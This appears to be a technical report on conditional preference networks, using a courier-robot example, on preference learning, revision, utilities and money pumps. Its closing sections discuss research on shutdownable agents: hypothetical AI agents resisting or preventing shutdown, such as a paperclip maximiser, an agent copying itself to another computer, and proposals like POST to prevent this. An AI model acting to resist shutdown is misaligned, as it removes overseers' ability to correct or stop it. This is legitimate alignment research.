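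The logarithm comes from a binary search. If being at the charger is better in one situation and worse in another, at least one variable that differs between the two must be a parent. The program switches half of the differing variables, asks again, and learns which half to search.

In Koriche and Zanuttini's example, a household robot lays out evening clothes for Susan, who is always late and changes at most one item. The robot uses each change to correct its current CP-net. On the first evening the white trousers are dirty, and Susan swaps the white shirt for a red one. On the second the black trousers are dirty, and she swaps the red shirt for a white one. Her preference about shirts must depend on something else, and the robot can tell from these two comparisons that it depends on the trousers.

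If every variable has at most one parent, the corrections can be pairs that differ in any number of variables. With v variables that matter, the program then needs at most v + 1 proposals and 4v + e⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons.

### Doing without proposals

Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, doubt that people can answer proposals, since few shoppers could read a CP-net and check it. Susan doesn't have to read one, but she corrects only the outfits the robot picks. Even if she stops making changes, the robot may still rank the other outfits incorrectly.

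Alanazi and colleagues therefore use comparisons alone. When every yes/no variable has a complete table and at most one parent, 2n + e log₂ n comparisons are enough. The program tests each variable twice, once with all the others at 0 and once with all the others at 1:

| Variable | Others at 0 | Others at 1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 ≻ 000 | 111 ≻ 011 | no parent |
| Q | 010 ≻ 000 | 111 ≻ 101 | no parent |
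| R | 000 ≻ 001 | 111 ≻ 110 | has a parent |

A seventh comparison identifies the parent of R. The designers prefer 101 to 100, although they preferred 000 to 001. Only the delivery differs between these two comparisons, so the parent is D.

The method depends on the limit of one parent per variable. It fails for the earlier example of the person who wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white one if they don't. Both tests use a matching suit, one all white and one all black, so the person chooses red both times and the program wrongly concludes that the shirt has no parents. To allow for two parents, the tests must include every combination of values for every pair of other variables. With four variables in all, four tests per variable are enough.

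If a variable can have any number of parents, the worst case requires one comparison for every arrow in the preference graph, or 5,120 for ten variables. People whose preferences about each variable don't depend on the other variables are the hardest to learn about, because the program has to rule out every possible parent.

Irrelevant variables also add comparisons, because the program has to test whether each variable matters before it can ignore it. Finding the courier's preferences among 1,000 variables could take about 4,020 comparisons.

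### Learning from choices and descriptions

A program may have to learn from whatever choices people make. Alanazi and colleagues cite a proof by Dimopoulos and colleagues that CP-nets without cycles can't be learned efficiently from arbitrary comparisons, even if each variable has at most two parents. These nets can be learned efficiently when each comparison is between outcomes that differ in only one variable.

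Online shops rarely observe such pairs, because customers choose from a whole page of products. Laing developed a method that scores possible nets against a history of these choices. In her experiments, the learned nets agreed well with the true preferences and with later choices.

People also give inconsistent answers about their preferences. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* presents an algorithm that tolerates such answers and reports tests on synthetic and real data.

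A language model could answer the comparisons on someone's behalf. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), a model read descriptions of the courses that simulated students wanted, then compared courses for them. It often made mistakes when prompted directly, especially if the description was long and named many courses. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced the errors. A designer using this approach for a CP-net should allow the answer "can't tell from the text", or the model will fill gaps with preferences that nobody stated.

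### When people think a rule has exceptions

People can often judge a case without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied this with the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant judged cases set in one of three places: a deli (12 cases), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one case, a customer who has dropped his spoon wants a new one without queuing again.

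Participants said whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also estimated how it would affect the person cutting in, several people in the line and the line as a whole, how likely the situation was, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Half gave their estimates first and half gave their judgements first. The order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 cases.

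The share of people who approved of cutting in varied gradually from case to case. A simple exception, such as "you may cut in if you don't want the main service", would have split the cases into two clear groups. The judgements correlated most strongly with the estimate of what would happen if everyone cut in, while the benefit to the person cutting in seemed to have no influence.

Awad and colleagues represent these results with a SEP-net, an extended CP-net with three layers of variables. Scenario variables, such as the place, describe the circumstances and have no preferences. Evaluation variables hold the estimates. Preference variables, which here take the value "acceptable" or "unacceptable", have ordinary preference tables. As with the courier's meetings, the net never compares outcomes from different scenarios.

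The researchers used statistical tests to decide which arrows to draw, but they don't report in the main text how often the finished net predicts a judgement, so it is unclear how well the model fits. Some of the arrows also rest on weak evidence. Judgements at the airport differed from those at the other two places, but the reasons for cutting in differed too, so the place may not explain the difference. To test whether the reason affects the estimates, the researchers compared every pair of cases on seven questions. This took 2,100 tests, of which about 105 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The net also can't represent people who make the same estimates but disagree about the verdict, because each row of a table gives a single verdict.

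### Attaching probabilities to the rows

A probabilistic CP-net can represent such disagreement. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2013) gives each row a probability of being true and treats the rows as independent, which produces a probability distribution over ordinary CP-nets. The probability that one outcome is better than another is the total probability of the nets in which it is better.

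Suppose the courier's designers are 90% sure that delivery is better, 80% sure that the robot should be at its charger after a delivery, and 70% sure that it should be away otherwise. Then 1_1 is better than 0_0 if delivery is better and "at charger" is the better value in at least one of R's two rows, because a chain can improve R either before or after the delivery. The probability is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.774.

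These numbers measure confidence in a statement. A 90% probability that quiet is better than noise doesn't mean that quiet matters a lot.

The probabilities can also summarise a group's preferences, but the independence assumption then causes errors. Suppose half the staff want the robot at its charger only after a delivery, and the other half want it there only when there was none. Each row gets a probability of 50%, so the model gives a 25% probability to "always at the charger", which nobody wants. But when two outcomes differ in only one variable, the probability that the first is preferred equals the share of people who prefer it.

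Bigot and colleagues found an efficient way to compute these probabilities when each variable has at most one parent and the two outcomes differ in only a few variables. For slightly more general graphs, the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle.

### Why preferences change

A correct net can go out of date. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, distinguish extrinsic preferences, which rest on other considerations, from intrinsic ones, which don't. Someone who eats fish for her cholesterol has an extrinsic preference, which may change if she learns that fish doesn't help. They argue that intrinsic preferences change too, although decision theorists usually assume that preferences change only when beliefs do. For example, people who become vegetarians for their health may miss bacon at first and later lose their taste for it, without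 learning anything new. People also discover options they had never heard of and so had no preferences about.

For extrinsic preferences, Cadilhac and colleagues propose a rule based on expected utility. For example, someone who prefers to go shopping by car normally switches to preferring the bus after hearing that all the car parks are full. But applying the rule first requires converting the CP-net into a utility function, and many functions fit the same net. The shopper can choose one that still ranks the car above the bus, which is why the rule includes the word "normally".

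The shopper could also keep the preference and rule out the car for today. Similarly, the courier's designers still want deliveries when the office is locked. Cadilhac and colleagues handle such cases by removing outcomes the agent considers too unlikely before it chooses.

### Changing as little as possible

When a new statement contradicts old ones, something has to go. Cadilhac and colleagues adapt the AGM theory of belief revision to CP-nets, and their method meets five conditions:

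- The revised net contains the new statement.
- It contains nothing that doesn't follow from the old statements and the new one.
- If the new statement contradicts nothing, all the old ones stay.
- The revised net is consistent, provided that the new statement is.
- Logically equivalent new statements lead to the same revision.

The method changes as few old statements as possible. If there is a choice, it drops preferences about child variables before preferences about their parents. If several revisions are still equally good, it keeps only what they share.

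If a table ranks a above b and b above c, and the new statement puts c above a, this last step discards both of the original comparisons. Haret and Wallner's ranking of comparisons can keep one of them. But if the resulting ordering is still incomplete, it isn't clear how to revise it again, because their procedure has to start from a complete ordering.

A new row can also cause a contradiction elsewhere in the net. If the courier's designers add that not delivering is better than delivering when the robot is at its charger, and change nothing else, they get the cycle between D and R described earlier. That cycle violates the consistency condition, so they would have to give up something more.

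### Reasoning from an incomplete net

Cadilhac and colleagues allow incomplete tables. A partial description represents every complete net that fits it, and two outcomes stay incomparable until someone adds a statement that ranks them. An agent can therefore start with the few preferences it knows and add others as it gets evidence, for example by watching what another player does in a game.

To predict a choice, they treat missing preferences as ties by default, which is risky. If the designers had written only the two rows for R, the default would make delivery and no delivery tie, which contradicts those rows, as shown earlier. Leaving the preference about delivery blank is safer.

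### The new ingredient

A diner prefers fish to soup and coffee to tea. One day she eats a delicious soup, asks what is in it, and hears of turmeric for the first time. She now prefers soup to fish when there is turmeric. Cadilhac and colleagues revise her net as follows, also adding preferences about wine:

| Variable | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| drink | coffee ≻ tea | coffee ≻ tea |
| turmeric | (unknown) | turmeric ≻ no turmeric |
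| meal | fish ≻ soup | with turmeric: soup ≻ fish; without: fish ≻ soup |
| wine | (unknown) | with fish: white ≻ red; with soup: red ≻ white |

The old preference for fish still holds in the row for meals without turmeric. The preference for coffee doesn't change, because it is unrelated to the discovery. The preference for wine depends on the meal, so the older tables don't have to change when it is added.

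But the new net doesn't quite fit the story, in which the diner finds that turmeric goes well with soup and badly with fish. The table ranks turmeric above no turmeric in every case, so fish with turmeric ranks above plain fish. Making turmeric depend on the meal would fix that, but it would create a cycle, because the meal already depends on turmeric. The cyclic net is consistent, but it leaves turmeric soup and plain fish incomparable, even though she prefers the soup. Merging the two variables into one, "dish", and ranking its four values solves the problem.

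### The smoker

A smoker prefers smoking to not smoking, and peace to being nagged by her friends. She believes they will nag her if she smokes, which rules out her best outcome, smoking in peace. Her CP-net doesn't rank smoking with nagging against not smoking in peace.

She then decides that peace matters more. Given peace, she now prefers not to smoke, but without it she would still rather have the cigarette. The revision adds an arrow from peace to smoking and keeps her old preference only in the row for a life without peace:

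peace, no smoking ≻ peace, smoking ≻ nagging, smoking ≻ nagging, no smoking.

This has the same form as the courier's order for D and R. The new arrow settles her dilemma because a parent outranks its child.

After months without cigarettes, her craving turns into aversion, though she has learned nothing new since the second net. The new statement, that not smoking is always better, replaces the one row that still ranked smoking first. Both rows in the third net now give the same order, so the arrow can be removed.

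People can sometimes foresee that their preferences might change. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn compared someone who is tempted to book an expensive holiday tonight with someone at a market who doesn't want to buy anything. If the first sleeps on it, or the second listens to the hawkers, each has an even chance of changing their mind. The two decision trees are identical, yet it seems wise to wait in the first case and to refuse to listen in the second. Cadilhac and colleagues distinguish the cases by adding a preference for acting on reason instead of impulse. Their nets then rank the options correctly, but only because they wrote a different row for each case, with waiting preferred in the first and not listening preferred in the second.

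### A new context or a new model

When a meeting starts, the courier's program selects another ordering, and when the meeting ends, the default applies again without anyone editing it. If the designers decide after a month of complaints that quiet should always come before delivery, they have to change the default itself. They can tell which kind of change they need by asking whether the old preference should return once the circumstances pass.

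The diner's case involves both kinds of change. Discovering turmeric changes her model once. If the kitchen later runs out of it, she just uses the other row.

Cadilhac and colleagues considered treating every change as a change of context. Each statement would hold in some unspecified context of its own, so no two could conflict. They rejected the idea because an agent would still need to know how these contexts are related, and they saw no plausible and efficient way to work that out.

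Revising a default can also leave its exceptions out of date. In the version of the courier with three independent goals, the default is D, Q, R and the meeting ordering is Q, D, R. Suppose the designers change the default to R, D, Q to stop robots from getting stranded. The meeting ordering still puts R last, so robots will keep getting stranded during meetings. If the designers had recorded the exception only as "Q above D", the program would combine it with the new default and get R, Q, D. Designers who store complete orderings therefore need to review every exception whenever they revise the default.

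## What is lost without numbers

An ordering without numbers ranks outcomes that are certain but leaves many gambles unranked, however carefully the designers elicit their statements. This is a problem for a courier robot, which often can't be sure where a route will lead. The robot also makes many choices in a row. If the ordering leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked too, a series of swaps that each look acceptable can leave the robot worse off than when it started.

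### A gamble the tables can't settle

Suppose the robot can take a short cut through a busy office. It has an even chance of getting through, which leads to the best outcome, 111. Otherwise it knocks over some chairs and goes back to its charger with the parcel undelivered, which is the worst outcome, 001. The other route certainly leads to 100, a noisy delivery that leaves the robot too far from its charger to return. As with the risky route in the earlier example, the tables don't determine which choice is better.

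Ranking more pairs of outcomes doesn't help. Both of these utility assignments fit the tables, and both also fit the complete order that results from adding D ▷ Q and Q ▷ R:

| | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 010 | 011 | 000 | 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | 13 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Second assignment | 15 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The two assignments differ only in how much a return to the charger adds after a delivery, 1 in the first and 3 in the second. The short cut's expected utility is 6.5 under the first, below the sure route's 7, and 7.5 under the second, above it.

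If delivery is worth d, quiet is worth q and a return after delivery is worth r, the short cut is worth (d + q + r)/2 and the sure route is worth d. The short cut is therefore better exactly when q + r is greater than d, that is, when quiet and return together are worth more than delivery. The designers have to make this one further comparison themselves, because they can't work it out from a ranking of the eight outcomes.

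### Putting utilities in the tables

One remedy is to put numbers in the CP-net itself. In the version that Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013) proposed in *UCP-Networks*, each row gives a utility for every value of its variable. The utility of an outcome is the sum of one number from each table:

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = f₁(X₁, U₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ, Uₙ),

where Uᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ. These rows produce the second assignment:

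| Variable | Condition | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| D | always | delivered 7, not delivered 0 |
| Q | always | quiet 5, noisy 0 |
| R | parcel delivered | at charger 3, away 0 |
| R | parcel not delivered | away 1, at charger 0 |

The graph must also be a correct CP-net for the ordering that the numbers produce. Suppose the designers gave only 1 to delivery and 4 to staying out without a delivery. Failure would then be better than delivery when the robot is away, but worse when it is at its charger. The preference about D would depend on R, and the graph has no arrow from R to D.

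Boutilier and colleagues proved that the numbers are acceptable exactly when every variable "dominates its children", meaning that changing the variable to a better value gains at least as much in its own table as it can lose in its children's tables. In the courier's net, a delivery gains 7 and can lose at most the 1 for staying out. A quicker test compares the smallest gap in a variable's table with the sum of the largest gaps in its children's tables, here 7 and 3. Numbers that pass the quick test are always acceptable, but some acceptable numbers fail it. If delivery were worth 2, for example, the numbers would fail the quick test but still be acceptable.

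With numbers, the forward sweep still finds the best outcome, and a program can compare two outcomes by adding, without searching for a chain of flips. But adding up separate tables assumes that the designers don't care whether noise and failure happen together. An even gamble between 111 and 000 must then be exactly as good as one between 101 and 010, because both give the same chance of quiet and the same chance of each combination of delivery and return. Designers who especially want to avoid noisy failures would need an arrow between D and Q.

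The designers don't have to supply exact numbers at the start. Boutilier and colleagues also describe a program that asks about the trade-offs only until it can recommend a nearly optimal choice. In the short-cut example, if delivery is worth 7 and quiet is worth 5, the designers only need to say whether a return is worth more than 2.

### Building utilities from the statements

A program can also construct a utility function from *ceteris paribus* statements alone. McGeachie (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, a thesis that Jon Doyle supervised, gives an algorithm that works for any finite set of yes/no variables. It can take exponential time, but it is faster when the variables fall into independent groups, because it can build a smaller function for each group and choose scaling factors to combine them.

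The resulting numbers make it easy to compare sure outcomes, but they aren't evidence about gambles, and McGeachie explicitly leaves expected utility aside. The courier shows what would happen if someone used such numbers for gambles anyway. Here are three ways to number its outcomes, all of which preserve every comparison in the tables:

| Utility of an outcome | 111 | 100 | 001 | The short cut |
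|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outcomes below it in the strict ranking D, Q, R | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3.5, worse than 100 |
| Number of outcomes below it in the CP-net's order | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3.5, better than 100 |
| Steps in the longest downward path from it in the Hasse diagram | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2, tied with 100 |

The programmer's choice of numbering would decide how much risk the robot takes.

### Keeping every utility function that fits

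A more cautious program keeps all the utility functions that fit the statements. It ranks one gamble above another only if every one of these functions gives the first gamble a higher expected utility. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) cites a theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley that supports this approach. The theorem shows that a broad class of agents with incomplete preferences can be represented by sets of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a desirability function.

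This method leaves the short cut and the sure route unranked, but it can rank some other gambles. Suppose a coin toss determines the result of each of two routes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 100 | 011 |
| Route B | 010 | 101 |

However the coin lands, the tables don't rank the two results. But route B has the higher expected utility under every utility function that fits the tables, because 101 is better than 100 and 010 is better than 011. If we swap heads and tails for route A, its chance of each result stays the same, and route B then gives the better result on both heads and tails.

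Philosophers call such cases "opaque sweetening" and disagree about them. Some hold that an agent needn't prefer a gamble if it is certain not to prefer the result. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) disagree in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They imagine someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet. In one gamble, a coin toss decides the career. A second gamble swaps heads and tails and adds a dollar to either salary. The chances of fulfilling work are the same and the pay is better, so the second gamble is better overall. This seems right for the courier too, if the designers care only about the outcomes and their chances.

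### Two rankings behind the courier's order

For sure outcomes, two complete rankings contain everything in the courier's order. One compares delivery and return first and uses quiet only to break ties:

111 ≻ 101 ≻ 110 ≻ 100 ≻ 010 ≻ 000 ≻ 011 ≻ 001.

The other, which also appeared earlier, compares quiet first:

111 ≻ 110 ≻ 010 ≻ 011 ≻ 101 ≻ 100 ≻ 000 ≻ 001.

The rankings disagree when one outcome is better on delivery and return and the other is better on quiet. This happens for exactly the six pairs that the CP-net does not order. Both rankings agree with the tables on the other 22 pairs.

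*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes such an agent as a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees. Such a committee can represent any finite ordering without cycles, and the smallest number of members it needs is the ordering's order dimension. The courier's order dimension is 2, because a single complete ranking can't leave any pair unranked.

To rank gambles, the committee's members need utilities as well as rankings. If each member numbers its own ranking from 7 down to 0, the short cut is worth 3.5 to both. The sure 100 is worth 4 to the member that puts delivery and return first, and 2 to the one that puts quiet first, so the first member prefers the sure 100 and the second prefers the short cut. With other numbers that fit the same rankings, they could agree. Wentworth left the extension to uncertainty as an open problem.

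### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have had. The usual argument that rational preferences have no gaps relies on one. Suppose the courier has a plan that leads to 110, a quiet delivery without a return. A dispatcher first offers to swap it for a plan that leads to 101, a noisy delivery with a return, and then offers to swap that for a plan that leads to 010, a quiet failure. The argument needs four premises:

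1. The robot may accept any swap that doesn't give it a worse outcome.
2. It judges each swap only by the outcome it would give up and the one it would get.
3. It knows in advance which swaps the dispatcher will offer, so a bad result isn't just due to ignorance.
4. If an agent's preferences let it end up with something worse than it could have kept, the preferences are defective.

The tables don't rank 110 against 101, or 101 against 010, so the robot may swap 110 for 101 and then 101 for 010. But 110 is better than 010, because the two differ only in whether the parcel arrives. After both swaps, the robot would have given up a delivery and gained nothing. According to Thornley, Ruth Chang suggested this type of argument in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

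The argument is weaker than the one against cycles of strict preference. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A wants to make every trade in the cycle. The courier's preferences only permit the two swaps, so it could refuse either of them without acting against any preference.

The trap needs an outcome that is unranked against two others, one of which is better than the other. The courier's order contains eight such triples. Adding D ▷ Q removes all of them, although 101/110 and 000/011 stay open. Every other outcome is now either above both members of an open pair or below both, so each pair behaves like a tie. A single utility function can therefore represent all the strict preferences:

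| Outcomes | 111 | 110, 101 | 100 | 010 | 011, 000 | 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The robot can still swap 110 for 101 and back again, but no series of permitted swaps makes it worse off.

This repair may fail in a more detailed model. Suppose the designers add a variable for speed, where fast is always better than slow, but don't give it any priorities. A fast 110 is better than a slow 110, and a slow 101 is unranked against both. The robot can therefore swap the fast 110 for the slow 101, and then the slow 101 for the slow 110. Designers who rely on a priority to prevent money pumps need to check for them again whenever they add a variable.

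### Keeping what it has

Wentworth avoids the money pump by rejecting the first premise. When the dispatcher offers 101, one committee member objects and the courier keeps 110, as it would under the earlier rule of staying on the current course unless another option is better.

But the robot can miss an improvement. Suppose it has a plan for 010, and the dispatcher offers to swap 010 for 101 and then 101 for 110. The robot refuses the first swap, so it never gets the second and ends with a quiet failure instead of a quiet delivery.

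Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, retract the 2019 claim that such agents follow no dominated strategy. They argue that the committee would do better to sign a contract that fills in its missing preferences. Their example is two people choosing a pizza, but the same contract works for the courier. Suppose that in 40 of 100 shifts, the robot has a plan for 010 and can swap it for 101. In another 20, it has a plan for 101 and can swap it for 110. The member that puts quiet first vetoes the 40 swaps, and the member that puts delivery and return first vetoes the 20.

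Before the shifts begin, the two members agree to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the quiet-first member gives up its veto on swaps from 010 to 101. The other member gives up its veto on swaps from 101 to 110 whatever the coin shows. On average, 20 shifts change from 010 to 101, and 20 change from 101 to 110. The expected number of noisy deliveries stays the same, but on average 20 quiet failures become quiet deliveries, which both members prefer.

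Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them, unless they behave like ties, and that a designer or a training process may fill them for it. They present the argument as informal and point out several weaknesses. For example, the members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. The members may also fail to find a contract that both want if they disagree about which offers are likely.

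The contract is attractive to the courier's designers if they would accept either result. If they left the pair open because they wanted the robot to ask them, the contract is less attractive, because it would replace their missing judgement with a coin toss.

### Remembering what it declined

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), rejects the second premise instead. Under his rule, an agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. A courier that has swapped 110 for 101 may keep 101, but it may not take 010, which is worse than 110. To follow the rule, the courier must remember its past options, but it doesn't need a new preference between 101 and 010.

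Thornley argues that the rule never forces the robot to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the robot has given up 110, and the rule forbids 010 and leaves only some outcome X. If X were worse than 010, it would also be worse than 110. Every result of the first swap would then be worse than 110, so a robot that looked ahead would have refused it.

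Petersen applies a similar idea to whole plans. He builds on Strong Maximality, a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues there that rational preferences need not be complete. An agent following Petersen's version compares all the plans available at the start, discards any that are worse than another, and picks any of the rest. When it has several acceptable ways to continue, it also rules out any that were worse than another plan earlier.

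For a courier that starts with 110, the possible results are 110, 101 and 010, and the rule excludes 010. If the courier starts with 010 and the offers come in the opposite order, the possible results are the same, so the rule again excludes 010. The courier avoids the loss in the money pump and gets the improvement that Wentworth's committee missed. Petersen proved that agents following the rule neither accept sure losses nor pass up sure gains, including in a broad class of cases where outcomes are uncertain.

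If the robot thinks a second offer from the dispatcher is likely but not certain, the first swap is a gamble. The robot needs a utility function, or a set of them, to compare that gamble with keeping its current plan. A rule about plans can stop the robot from choosing a clearly worse gamble, but it can't make this comparison.

The agent programs described earlier would need changes to use either rule, because they choose a plan for one goal at a time and don't record what they declined. The rules also make the robot's choices depend on its history. A courier that has given up 110 must refuse 010, but one that started with 101 may accept it.

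### Do the gaps survive?

An agent that follows such rules for long enough might end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this worry "trammelling" and argues that people who raise it confuse what an agent may choose with what it does choose. A mule that can't rank hay against water may walk towards either. Once it sets off, its destination is predictable, but it could have gone the other way.

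New options that the agent didn't foresee can force some of its later choices. But Petersen proved that if the options fall into separate classes, with every pair comparable within a class and no pair comparable across classes, the agent's choice between the best options of different classes always remains open. This result doesn't cover the courier, whose outcomes don't fall into such classes because 111 is comparable to both 110 and 101, which aren't comparable to each other.

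In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the agent completes its preferences at the start. Once it has picked a plan, it acts like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. If one acceptable plan lets people press a shutdown button and another prevents this, an agent that picks the second will resist them from then on. It may be harmless for the courier robot to commit to one of two acceptable routes. But if the designers left a gap in its preferences because they wanted it to stay neutral, they need to know how it will behave after it has chosen.

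### Leaving gaps on purpose

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes using gaps to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of equal length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

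In this report's terms, each length has its own conditional ordering, and there is no ordering across lengths. The same is true of the courier's meetings, but the courier can't choose whether there is a meeting, while an AI agent may be able to influence when people shut it down. Leaving out a comparison is usually a mistake when the agent can affect which case occurs, as it was in the town's rule about dogs. Here the designers leave it out because they want the agent to have no reason to influence the length.

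If an agent were merely indifferent between trajectories of different lengths, a slight improvement to the longer one would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Under POST, the agent still lacks a preference between them, however much the longer one improves.

The argument has to cover gambles, because an agent is never certain when people will shut it down. Thornley argues that a competent agent always gives every possible length of time before shutdown at least a tiny probability, so resisting and allowing shutdown involve the same possible lengths with different probabilities. He then adds a condition he calls Neutrality, which says that an agent with no preference among lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Similarly, someone with no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel wouldn't bribe the owner to bias the wheel.

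His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| Option | If shut down early | If shut down late | Probability of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length and allows shutdown, because that gives one more paperclip in both cases. Thornley concludes that such an agent won't resist if resisting takes resources it could have used for its goals. He expects resistance to take such resources in almost all situations.

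To be useful, the agent also has to invest for the future, so Thornley extends the rule. The agent adds up its expected utilities for each length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose one option earns a dollar now, and another earns three dollars later if the agent is still running. If utility is measured on the same scale for both lengths, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

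The agent ignores the probabilities, so if the investment earned only $1.50, it would score 1.5 and the agent would reject it, even with a 99% chance of receiving the money. Designers could correct this by giving longer trajectories more weight, but they would have to choose the weights during training. The proposal also removes only one kind of comparison and keeps the numbers, since it requires a complete set of preferences over gambles within each length.

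### Objections to the proposal

Money pumps threaten POST because it creates so many gaps. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. He adds that if designers can train an agent to do this, they needn't worry that some philosophers consider it irrational.

Francis and Gustafsson give a counterexample to Negative Dominance, one of the conditions Thornley uses to get from preferences between trajectories to preferences between gambles. The condition requires that if one gamble is better than another, at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's. Suppose a job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and a mystery offer has an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Someone may be unable to rank the job against either result but still prefer it to the mystery offer, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. If Francis and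 Gustafsson are right, rational agents can violate the condition. Thornley's proposal could still work, since he also suggests training agents directly to have no preference between gambles that involve different trajectory lengths.

Thornley describes cases in which Neutrality doesn't prevent resistance. An agent might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the best place for it. Designers can guard against such accidents by providing several ways to shut the agent down. A harder case arises when surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence of the agent's power. In a modified paperclip example, resisting still produces nothing before an early shutdown, but the agent expects 10 paperclips if it resists and survives. Neither option is now better for both lengths, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. The extended rule wrongly favors resisting, because with equal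 scales allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 10.

Thornley replies that surviving after only a slight effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put few resources into resisting, and its chance of survival would rise very little, by only 0.01 percentage points in his example. This makes the case less worrying, but only if weak resistance is ineffective, which may not be true of an agent that can easily copy itself to another computer.

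Whether training can produce these preferences is an empirical question. The training method lowers an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Thornley reports that it worked well in simple reinforcement-learning agents. But a deployed agent never chooses between trajectories whose lengths are certain, so the neutrality it learns in training has to carry over to choices between gambles.

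In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue more broadly against requiring a single utility function. They say that people may have values with no common measure, and suggest CP-nets as one way to represent the resulting gaps in their preferences. They also argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It isn't necessary if agents with such gaps can avoid exploitation, and it isn't sufficient because it doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

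They propose building AI tools with "locally coherent" preferences, which may be complete for one task without ranking results across tasks. Thornley credits them with observing that conditions like POST could be useful wherever designers want preferences within contexts but none between them. For example, the designers of a courier that could interrupt meetings would want it to choose well both during a meeting and outside one, but wouldn't want it to have any reason to end the meeting.
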